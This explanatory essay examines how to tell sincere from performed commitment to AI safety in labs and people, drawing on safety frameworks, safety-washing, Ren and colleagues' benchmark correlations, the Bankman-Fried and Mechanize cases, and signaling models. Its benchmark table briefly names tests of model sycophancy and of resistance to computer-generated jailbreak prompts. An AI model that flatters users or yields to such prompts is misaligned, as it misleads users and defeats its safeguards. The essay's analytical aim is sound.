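# Telling sincere from performed commitment to AI safety in people and organizations

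## What makes a commitment to AI safety sincere or performed?

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. Many people and companies that build AI say they care about safety. Their commitment is sincere if they would give up something of value for safety when the two conflict, even when nobody is watching. It is performed if they say the right things and visibly act on them only as long as doing so benefits them.

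The distinction matters because a reputation for caring about safety can bring in customers, recruits and investors, and may persuade a government to leave a company alone. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has tried to position it as the one most committed to building AI safely. A company's leaders might want that position because they care about safety or because it helps sales, and one person can have both motives.

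A disposition is a fact about what someone would do, just as a glass can be brittle even if nobody has dropped it. Someone can therefore be sincerely committed without ever having made a sacrifice, and someone who has never faced a real conflict may not know whether they are. Commitment also comes in degrees. A company might accept a month's delay to fix a dangerous flaw but refuse a year's, so we usually need to ask how much it would give up for safety as well as whether it is committed.

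Economists and philosophers have a stricter notion of commitment. In a 1977 essay, Amartya Sen distinguished it from self-interest and sympathy, as Peter and Schmid (2005) summarize in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. People act from sympathy when helping others makes them feel better, and from commitment when they feel compelled to act even if it leaves them worse off. By Sen's definition, an engineer who would quit a reckless company because staying would make her miserable is acting from sympathy. But she would still give up her salary for safety, and that is enough for anyone who has to rely on her to count her as sincere.

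### Frontier labs and safety frameworks

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers those five along with Mistral in France and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Its panel of seven outside experts gave the highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

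Much of what these companies promise is in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of such policies as "if-then commitments", in which a company commits to a stated step if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. For instance, one trigger in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

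METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Companies first published frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, so having a framework reveals less about a company's motives than it did in 2023. Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's.

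### Belief, willingness, competence and freedom

People who ask whether a lab "really cares" about AI safety tend to conflate four questions: whether the lab believes the risk is real, whether it is willing to make sacrifices to reduce that risk, whether it is competent to do so, and whether it is free to do so.

Sincerity as defined above depends on what someone is willing to sacrifice for safety, which is a matter of priorities and not of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Many smokers believe that cigarettes kill but keep smoking. A company head who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at only one in a thousand may still sacrifice a lot to lower it, because so much is at stake.

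Competence is also separate from sincerity. A lab could spend a tenth of its budget on tests that miss the dangerous behavior. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that researchers present as measures of safety mostly track a model's general capability. A team could therefore work in good faith for years to raise a "safety" score that would have risen anyway as models grew. A lab's freedom to act on its commitment depends on boards, investors, laws and competitors. A sincere lab can still build a dangerous system if it lacks competence or freedom.

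Sincere and performed commitment are hard for outsiders to tell apart. Suppose four people each run an AI company. Each gives speeches about the risk, employs a safety team and has promised in a published framework to hold back any model that fails certain tests. A month before a big release, each company's new model fails one of the tests, and only a handful of insiders know.

- The pretender thinks the risk is science fiction and took up the language because recruits and ministers liked it. She files the result away and releases the model.
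- The self-deceiver believes every word of his own speeches. Reading the test report, he finds that the test was badly designed. He found the same thing last time. He releases the model with a clear conscience.
- The drifting believer would have closed the company over such a result back when it had twenty employees. Years of success have since persuaded her that the risk is smaller than she feared, and that the world is better off with her company in front. She releases the model and rewrites the framework to match her present views.
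- The overruled believer wants to wait. His investors tell him that they will replace him with someone who won't, and a rival with weaker safeguards plans to release a similar model in two weeks. He releases the model.

To an outsider, all four behave the same way up to the failed test and again on release day. They differ in what each would do if circumstances changed. Without the rival and the impatient investors, the overruled believer would wait, while the pretender would still go ahead. If the test result were on a front page, the pretender would probably wait too, at least until the coverage faded.

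The self-deceiver is harder to catch, because he would pass any test of honesty. Perhaps the only sign is that, over many decisions, his doubts about the evidence always favor release. The drifting believer is hard to judge fairly, because people should change their minds when the evidence changes, and a lower estimate of the risk after years of uneventful releases may be reasonable. The change is suspect if her opinion has followed the company's revenue rather than the evidence, but in a growing company revenue and reassuring evidence may well increase together. Her commitment was sincere when she founded the company and no longer is, at least when that much revenue is at stake, though she may never have lied.

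Sociologists sometimes use "sincere" differently. Erving Goffman, who described social life as a kind of theater, considered a performer sincere if he believes in the part. At the extreme, the performer "can be fully taken in by his own act", as quoted in ReviseSociology's 2016 summary of *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*. A self-deceiver is therefore sincere in Goffman's sense, though not when judged by what he would give up.

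*The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (Goffman, 1956) also shows why the definition of sincerity has to cover behavior when nobody is watching. It observes that performers who cannot meet every standard at once will often drop the ones whose loss they can conceal. When customers judge a service on speed and quality, quality tends to slip first because anyone can see that a service is slow. An AI company may likewise hurry its tests to avoid a late release, since everyone would see the delay and hardly anyone outside would see that the tests were hurried.

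A lab that cares about safety but yields to competition can make the same promise as a lab that only pretends to care. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these offers depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and that no company committed to moving first. A lab that would gladly stop but feared handing the lead to a less careful competitor would word its offer this way, and so would a lab that expected the conditions never to be met.

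The appeal to rivals has a real basis. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat it as a coordination problem, because one company's precautions achieve less when others do not take comparable ones. They quote Google DeepMind's framework, in which effective protection for society depends on "all relevant organizations" providing similar levels of it. The argument is sound as far as it goes, so people who would not stop under any conditions can use it just as easily.

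### Commitment in an organization

People within a company can have different motives. Its founders may care about safety while its newer executives care about growth, or the staff may care about safety more than either. The budget may favor safety research while the rules for approving a release favor speed. It makes more sense, then, to ask whether the company, given its people, money and rules about who decides, would give something up for safety when safety conflicts with its other goals.

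An organization's decision rules can matter more than how anyone there feels about safety. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body. It also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executive leadership. Where executives have the last word, safety staff can be entirely sincere and still have very little influence when the two groups disagree. Conversely, a company with indifferent leaders might act like a committed one if its rules constrained them.

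Sociologists call the gap between an organization's formal policy and its daily practice decoupling. The classic account, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), set out to explain why organizations build so many departments, policies and procedures that seem to have little effect on the work. They argued that society expects certain structures of any respectable organization, and that adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it support and resources, whether or not the organization works better as a result. Following the formal rules strictly would interfere with the work, so organizations keep the structure but let practice differ from it. They leave goals vague, leave judgment to professionals and make inspection ceremonial. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, "treat, not cure, patients", and try to ignore information on cure rates.

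The same thing could happen in a frontier lab that has a safety team, a framework and a review board, all in good order, but where somebody else has already fixed the release date. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organization produces, and they included research and development units among their cases. Safety work is also very hard to judge, because its product is harm that did not happen. This argument extends their theory and is not a finding about AI companies. Their 1977 paper offers propositions to test rather than measurements.

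Decoupling can happen without anyone pretending. Meyer and Rowan argued that the confidence such ceremonies create is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may be the best way to get people to try their hardest when a situation is muddled. An organization can therefore perform a commitment that nearly everyone inside it sincerely holds.

### The word "safety-washing"

Safety-washing means presenting work, products or a company as serving safety more than they do. The word is modeled on greenwashing, a term the environmentalist Jay Westerveld applied to hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet while saving money on laundry. Critics of the technology industry later used "ethics-washing" to describe companies that professed ethical principles for AI without acting on them.

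The term "safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing", took hold among people worried about catastrophic risk from AI after Adam Scholl published *Safetywashing* on the forum LessWrong on July 1, 2022. Scholl began with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that, by his account, the oil company Chevron maintained for little money and spent many millions advertising on television. He expected similar behavior in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, because the field was attracting money and attention. He thought it had already started, and pointed to a new company that was training models to operate every kind of software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl popularized the word but may not have coined it, since one reader replied that it had been common in AI ethics circles in 2018.

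When the post came out, the people building powerful AI and the people worried about it were often the same people, or at least friends. A month later, an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared this to a single "fossil fuel community" in which people from Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties.

Scholl was gentler than many who have used the word since. He guessed that the hotel signs did slightly more good than harm, and he was sure some of the people who put them up earnestly cared. But he suspected hotels would care less about wasted water if water were cheaper. The test for a performed commitment is whether the behavior continues when the payoff is removed.

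Lizka Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, widened the idea to include misleading people into thinking that safety is a big priority for a company. One of her examples was a company that sets up a safety team, shows it off to journalists and gives it little power. She also worried that companies able to win approval with a label would have less reason to do the work. She accepted a reader's objection that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody agrees on the right approach to AI safety, so the word "safety-washing" might be used to attack people with a different opinion.

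Later uses of the phrase support the objection. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), academic critics applied it to a whole government summit, partly because the British prime minister had given a platform there to Elon Musk, whose safety record they called abysmal. Critics also disagree about which harms count. Vaintrob complained, among other things, about companies that say "safety" and mean only that their models are unbiased and polite. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, makes nearly the opposite complaint about Anthropic. She faults the company for dwelling on future catastrophes and neglecting the harm that chatbots do now, and she read a 2026 change to its framework as dropping a "veneer of safety".

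AI companies do little to settle what "safety" covers. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyzed 75 public safety documents from three AI companies and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments while leaving it unclear who is accountable. To check an accusation of safety-washing, one has to know which harm the accuser means and what the company led people to believe about it. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't establish the company's motive, because a company that would give up a great deal for safety can still exaggerate how safe its products are.

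## Why does a safety cause attract people and firms that do not share it?

People and companies can benefit from being associated with AI safety whether or not they care about the risk. Companies may gain customers, recruits and lighter regulation, and a researcher may get a job or a grant. Someone who wants to build very powerful technology for a very high salary may also have a clearer conscience if their job title includes the word "safety".

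Donors to a safety cause can offer large sums. In late 2021 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give away about $100 million over the following year. The Future Fund, part of his foundation, existed to reduce threats to humanity's survival, including those from AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the fund, described these plans on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal* (2024). The prospect of such funding gave anyone whose work could pass for risk reduction a good reason to describe it that way.

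### How rewards change who applies

Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the people it was least meant for, because whoever makes the offer can't tell them from everyone else. In the standard example, a generous health insurance policy appeals most to people who expect to fall ill.

Suppose an AI safety organization advertises a job while the field is obscure and badly paid. A hundred people apply, and 80 of them are sincere. Then pay and prestige rise. The same hundred people apply, along with 200 others, of whom 20 are sincere. The sincere share of applicants has fallen from 80% to 33%, although no one has become less sincere. If the organization hired 30 applicants at random, it could expect 10 to be sincere, compared with 24 before.

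The newcomers differ from earlier applicants because of when they applied. Many of the people who cared most about the risk had already applied when there was little else to gain, so better pay mostly attracts people who had stayed away because of the pay. Some of them are sincere but need the money for rent or to support their children. The figure of 20 sincere newcomers in 200 is an assumption, and if 160 were sincere, the overall share of sincere people would stay at 80%.

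The number of sincere applicants has also risen, from 80 to 100. An employer who could recognize them would be better off for having raised pay, so whether the raise helps depends largely on how well the employer screens applicants. If it screens badly, the problem can grow without any further rise in pay. If 20 of the sincere applicants dislike the new crowd and go elsewhere, the sincere share of applicants drops to 80 in 280, or 29%. The people hired this year will also help choose next year's hires. Much the same can happen with firms once signing an industry's pledge starts to reassure regulators.

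### Geeks, mops and sociopaths

The writer David Chapman described a similar decline in *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (2015). In his account, a subculture begins when a few creators invent something new, such as a musical genre or a political theory, and fanatics support them by putting on events and dealing with accountants. Chapman calls both groups geeks because they love what was created. If the subculture is exciting enough, it also draws "mops" (from "member of the public"), who come to have a good time and contribute as little as they can. The geeks welcome them at first, partly because their money lets some creators quit their day jobs. But mops prefer a milder version of the original creation, and some creators provide it.

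Once there are enough mops to exploit, the "sociopaths" arrive (Chapman uses the word informally, not as a diagnosis). They dress and talk like the creators, only better, and the mops can't tell the difference. They raise prices, take most of the money and status, and move on when the subculture is no longer cool.

In AI safety, even someone who was kind to everyone could be a "sociopath" in Chapman's sense, as long as they were indifferent to whether AI turned out safe. Chapman's account also includes an audience, the "mops", which the applicant count leaves out. He thinks geeks are fairly good at spotting the impostors but can't eject them, because the mops outnumber the geeks and don't care. In AI safety, the audience might be journalists, ministers and donors, and a smooth speaker may well impress them more than the researcher who did the work.

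Chapman gives no data, however, and does not follow any real subculture through the cycle. He suggests that six mops per geek is about ideal and that more than ten is unworkable, but does not explain where either number comes from. He also concedes that his categories are "nebulous" and that people move between them, which would make it hard to count how many people are in each.

Another account explains the same decline without any opportunists. In Astral Codex Ten's *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, Scott Alexander writes that he hasn't seen many sociopath takeovers. While a movement is growing, he argues, anyone with a little talent can gain status by doing something new. Once the easy ideas are used up and other people already run the conferences and newsletters, an ambitious newcomer can gain status only by taking it from somebody else. So people start fights, and each faction may decide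 that sociopaths have taken over, even though the newcomers are as ethical and committed as the founders and "just more desperate". Alexander names no cases either, because he didn't want to make embarrassing private matters public. To choose between the two accounts, we would need to know whether late joiners are less committed than early ones, which neither writer measured.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

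Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. He arrived too early to be a good example of a sociopath in Chapman's sense, though his story otherwise sounds like one.

MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when the movement hardly had a name. Bankman-Fried was about 20, had been active on a forum about utilitarian ethics (the view that one should do the most good overall), and was campaigning for veganism. They talked about "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Six months later he had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street, and MacAskill thinks he went on to give away perhaps half of what he earned there. He then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and in 2019 FTX, an exchange where other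 people could trade. By the end of 2021 investors valued FTX at $40 billion, and he was saying he would give away nearly all of his fortune.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. It had misused its customers' money, and over a million of them could not withdraw their deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

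Shortly after FTX collapsed, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked Sam Bankman-Fried in a direct message whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". Futurism reported that he replied "Yeah", then "I mean that's not *all* of it" and "But it's a lot." Piper had been asking about his earlier statements that some things are wrong even when they serve the greater good. He may have been disowning those limits while still believing in the goal, though many people read his reply as a confession that his altruism had been an act.

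Testimony from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, fits this second reading. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian and thought rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't fit into that framework (Fortune, 2023).

All of these witnesses had something at stake. Molly White argued in her newsletter that Bankman-Fried was giving interviews about the collapse only to stay out of prison, and urged readers to remember that. She also reported that he asked Piper to take the article down, saying he hadn't meant the messages to be on the record. The request could mean he had been unusually candid, or only that he disliked how the messages looked in print. Ellison was testifying for the prosecution. MacAskill had brought Bankman-Fried into the movement and would look foolish if Bankman-Fried had been pretending all along.

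MacAskill argues that if Bankman-Fried had been pretending all along, he would have had to start at about 20, when effective altruism offered little money or fame, and keep it up for a decade. MacAskill calls this "the most wild long con ever". He accepts that power may have corrupted Bankman-Fried later, and that Bankman-Fried may have believed he was acting for a good cause after other motives had taken over.

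It seems more likely than not that he was sincere at the start. If he did donate half of his salary, that was a real sacrifice. His later gifts are much weaker evidence, because his companies were misusing customers' money and it is unclear how much of what he gave away was his.

The people around Bankman-Fried were also watching for the wrong failing. Several colleagues had left Alameda in an early dispute and called him reckless. When FTX thrived, they decided they had misjudged him or he had matured, and one of them kept most of his life savings on the exchange. In 2021 MacAskill's main worry was that Bankman-Fried would break his promise to donate, as rich people usually do, but Bankman-Fried was keeping it. An AI company could likewise be sincere about preventing a catastrophe and still lie to its customers or regulators.

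### Mechanize

Sometimes a person who seems to have betrayed the cause never agreed with it. On April 17, 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI models could learn to do people's jobs. Its aim was to automate all labor "as soon as possible". They called the market "absurdly large" because American workers earn about $18 trillion a year.

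All three founders had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 to study and forecast AI progress. Many people worried about AI risk had thought Epoch was on their side. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause AI development, told Besiroglu he was doing "the opposite of keeping the world safe" and called him a traitor.

She would be right if he had let people believe he wanted to slow AI down and used their trust to gain money or contacts. But Epoch said its purpose was to study what drives AI and forecast its effects on the economy and society. Someone who hopes for rapid automation could do that work honestly and well. The founders also stated their aim openly, whereas someone feigning concern for safety would have had good reason to call the new company a safety project.

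Their openness in April 2025 doesn't prove that they were equally open before. What they told colleagues and donors while at Epoch would be better evidence. If they never hid their views, their critics were wrong to infer a commitment from their employer's name.

### Capability research under a safety label

Mechanize's founders could move easily from studying AI progress to speeding it up because the two take many of the same skills. The overlap also makes it easy to present research that makes models more capable as safety research. For example, a lab might train a larger model, find that it repeats fewer falsehoods, and announce progress on safety.

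Ren and colleagues tried to measure how often this could happen. They gave each AI model a capability score based on a dozen standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the results on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in test results among the 26 chat models in the study.

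They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. This measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. In the table below, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

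| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
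| GCG | Resists computer-generated prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user favors | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. On others, such as the tests for sycophancy and weapons knowledge, more capable models did worse, so a lab could not raise its score on those just by training a bigger model.

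Ren and colleagues describe several ways capability work gets labeled as safety work. Companies report flattering benchmarks to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are paying attention. Researchers describe their projects in terms of safety to appeal to grantmakers. And people tend to accept whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research, so work can get the label without anyone being dishonest.

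A benchmark's creators can't do much to prevent misuse. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes some questions whose answers are clear from the text, which its creators added only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety result, even though they had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

These benchmarks still have some value despite the high correlations. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods may be safer in that respect, even if it improved only because it is bigger. Ren and colleagues reply that safety researchers should work on problems that scale will not fix, and that developers should claim to have made a model safer only if safety improved by more than capability alone would explain. Greater capability also brings new dangers, so a more truthful model may still be riskier overall.

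A comparison across models is also weak evidence of whether a particular technique improved a particular model. Across language models, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when Ren and colleagues used a measure that separates confidence from accuracy. They accept that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing techniques on a single model.

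The figures date from 2024, and the most capable models in the study, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far less capable than today's. A benchmark that was independent of capability then may not be now. Ren and colleagues expected this and recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

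## When does a costly act show that a commitment is real?

Any AI company can say that it cares about safety, and saying so is about as easy when it is false as when it is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A taxi driver believes a passenger who tells him where she is going, because she has no reason to mislead him.

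Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled communication between two parties whose interests only partly coincide. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how risky a project is on a scale from 0 to 100. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium (when neither could do better by changing strategy alone), the sender divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. A lab whose interests were close to a regulator's might reveal whether a model's risk was low, medium or high, but it would reveal less if their interests were further apart. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when interests are identical, and it reveals nothing useful when one side's gain is the other's loss.

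Claims of sincerity are hard to judge because sincere labs and pretenders want listeners to believe the same thing. If a particular statement convinced regulators that a lab was sincere, every pretender would make it, and regulators would learn to ignore it. For this reason, Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a statement of ethical commitment can signal ethical intent only if it reliably accompanies ethical behavior.

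Statements are more credible when lying has consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying has no such consequences, to verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but can't lie. California's Senate Bill 53 moved safety frameworks away from cheap talk by adding legal penalties. The penalties make a lab's promises easier to rely on, but a lab that keeps them may only be avoiding the penalties.

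### When a delay separates sincere labs from pretenders

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could identify good workers before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it is harder for the less productive workers, so *y* units of education cost a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else.

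A less productive worker who met the requirement would be left with 2 − *y\**, so she does better to skip it if *y\** is more than 1. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − *y\**/2, so he does better to meet it if *y\** is less than 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer is right about what it indicates.

The same reasoning applies to a lab deciding whether to delay a release for safety testing. A lab that thinks only of the consequences for itself will delay if the trust it gains is worth more than the delay costs. The delay therefore separates sincere labs from pretenders when

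cost to a sincere lab < value of trust < cost to a pretender.

Suppose a sincere lab loses 2 from a month's delay and a pretender loses 6. If the trust a lab earns by delaying is worth 4, only the sincere lab delays, because it comes out 2 ahead and a pretender would end up 2 behind. If that trust is worth 8, both labs delay, and if it is worth only 1, neither does. Outsiders learn nothing in either case because both labs act the same way.

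The delay might cost the pretender more even if both labs lost the same revenue. Say each loses 6, but the sincere lab values an extra month of safety testing at 4, so its net cost is 2. Spence allowed for this kind of difference, since he counted psychological costs as well as money.

But costs can also differ for reasons unrelated to sincerity. A pretender whose model isn't ready, or who lacks the computers to serve more customers, loses almost nothing by delaying a release and can take credit for caution. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that skeptics suspected Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because it lacked capacity, while the company said its only motive was safety.

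A suitable sacrifice may not be available either. If trust is worth 4 and costs rise in proportion to time, a week's delay costs the two labs about 0.5 and 1.5, so both would accept it. A three-month delay costs them 6 and 18, so neither would. If those were the only options, an observer couldn't use a delay to tell the labs apart. Spence made the same point about education that is available only in large units.

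Spence also showed that a requirement can reveal nothing because everyone meets it. If an employer assumes that anyone without a degree is unproductive, even unproductive workers may find a degree worth the cost. Spence called the result "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Safety frameworks may have become a similar requirement, since a frontier lab without one would look reckless.

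Two of Spence's assumptions fit AI labs badly. In his model, employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and can correct mistaken beliefs. Outsiders may never learn whether a lab was sincere, so they could misread its delays for years. Spence also assumed that people enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, but the same few labs release models repeatedly.

### Why the size of a sacrifice can mislead

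A bigger sacrifice is not necessarily better evidence of commitment. Biologists have argued about a similar question since 1975, when Amotz Zahavi proposed that features such as the peacock's tail demonstrate a male's quality because they burden him. In its most common form, this handicap principle holds that a signal must burden the signaler to be reliable.

In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve if each increase in display costs low-quality males more than high-quality males. He concluded that the model vindicated Zahavi's handicap principle. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the model supported a different idea. In their view, honesty depends on how much cheating would cost relative to honest signaling, and the total cost of honest signaling is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. They think biologists should retire the handicap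 principle.

In one model, honest signals cost nothing to send. Two animals compete for food, and each can signal that it is strong or weak. A weak animal that signals strength will scare off other weak animals, but it may also have to fight a strong one. If the expected injury outweighs the extra food, the weak animal does better to signal honestly. The risk of that injury deters cheating, and honest animals don't face it.

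Suppose trust is worth 8 to any lab. A sacrifice that costs every lab 7 doesn't distinguish sincere labs from pretenders, however painful it looks, because both will make it. If an act costs a sincere lab nothing and a pretender 9, only the sincere lab will do it. Showing outsiders the raw results of safety tests might come close to this, since it would mostly hurt a lab that had been hiding bad results, though it could also expose trade secrets.

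Trust may also be worth more to a pretender. If it is worth 4 to a sincere lab but 8 to a pretender who plans to exploit it, a delay that costs them 2 and 6 respectively no longer tells them apart, because both gain by delaying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds this problem in relations between states. It asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that did intend to dominate would have even more to gain from calming its adversaries first, so it would make any sacrifice a peaceful state would.

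### How far one act should change a belief

Real acts rarely sort sincere labs from pretenders perfectly. Bayes' rule gives the right change in belief when an act is merely more common among sincere labs:

P(sincere | act) = P(act | sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ [P(act | sincere) × P(sincere) + P(act | pretender) × P(pretender)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that a lab is sincere given that it took the act.

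Suppose we think a lab has a 30% chance of being sincere. It then does something that 80% of sincere labs and 40% of pretenders would do. Out of 100 such labs, 24 of the 30 sincere ones would act, and so would 28 of the 70 pretenders. The chance that a lab that acted is sincere is therefore 24 in 52, or 46%. If only 10% of pretenders would act, that would be 7 labs, and the chance would be 24 in 31, or 77%.

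| Sincere labs that act | Pretenders that act | Belief if the lab acts | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |

The last row describes a drastic act, such as abandoning a profitable model. Few sincere labs would do this, so not doing it reveals very little about a lab. But pretenders would do it much less often than sincere labs, so a lab that does it is probably sincere.

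Evidence from several acts adds up only if the acts are independent. If a sincere lab is twice as likely as an insincere one to perform each of two unrelated acts, seeing both would raise a 30% belief that the lab is sincere to 63%. But if the lab delayed a release and enlarged its safety team as parts of one publicity plan, the second act would add little to the first.

The hardest number to estimate is how many pretenders would take the same action, since a successful pretender looks sincere. Two people can look at the same delay by a company and disagree about what it shows because one thinks most pretenders would have delayed too. They might make more progress by discussing what the company lost and gained by delaying.

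### How signals lose their meaning

A costly act can stop being good evidence of commitment once people start rewarding it. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who differ in altruism and greed and who also care about their reputation or self-respect. A reward, whether money or admiration, makes it harder to tell why someone did a good deed. This doubt reduces the credit people get for good deeds, so a reward may lead to only a few more of them, or even to fewer.

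Public praise for AI companies that delay risky models could have this effect. In the earlier example, praise that raised the value of trust from 4 to 8 would make delay worthwhile for pretenders. If praise raised the share of pretenders who delay from 10% to 40%, confidence that a lab that delayed is sincere would fall from 77% to 46%, even though nothing about that lab had changed. The praise might still be a good idea, since a pretender's delay also gives safety testers more time.

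Sacrifices that a company made quietly, and that outsiders learned of only later, are better evidence because the company probably wasn't seeking applause, though it may have had other selfish reasons for them. Rosenstock points out that anything a company visibly does can serve as a signal, whether or not the company meant it as one.

Signals also weaken when they become easier to fake. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* discusses research on a job market where written applications helped employers recognize able workers until AI made good applications easy to write. The researchers estimated that wages fell 5% as a result. Employers found suitable workers for fewer jobs, and the market came to favor less able workers over more able ones. Long, careful safety documents may lose some of their value as evidence for the same reason.

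A patient pretender can build a long record of good behavior, even though such a record seems harder to fake. In Joel Sobel's 1985 paper, *A Theory of Credibility*, someone relies repeatedly on an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, for decisions that vary in importance. An enemy can earn trust by giving good advice while little is at stake, then exploit that trust by lying when the stakes are high enough.

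For example, suppose a pretender could save 1 in an ordinary year by skipping safety tests, but would lose trust worth 10 if anyone found out. It runs the tests every year until skipping them would let it beat a rival to a product worth 50, and then it skips them. If every pretender behaved this way, a 30% belief in a lab's sincerity should still be 30% after nine ordinary years of testing. If instead a tenth of the remaining pretenders revealed themselves each year, nine years of testing would raise the belief to about 53%. That still leaves almost an even chance that the lab will skip the tests when it has the most to gain.

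Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty they call the power shift problem. How a government behaves while other states can constrain it may not show what it would do once AI had made it far stronger than they are. Penalties that are large today may also seem trivial if AI brings enormous economic growth. A frontier lab's past sacrifices may likewise have been small compared with what it could later gain by breaking its word, although governments and courts can restrain a company in ways that no one can restrain a superpower.

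Their other worry, the type shift problem, can arise even when the original commitment was sincere. Standard signaling models assume that the sender's motives stay fixed, but governments replace their officials, and officials change their minds. The same happens in companies, so a delay that showed real commitment among a lab's founders may be weak evidence about the executives who run it ten years later.

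### Four kinds of cost

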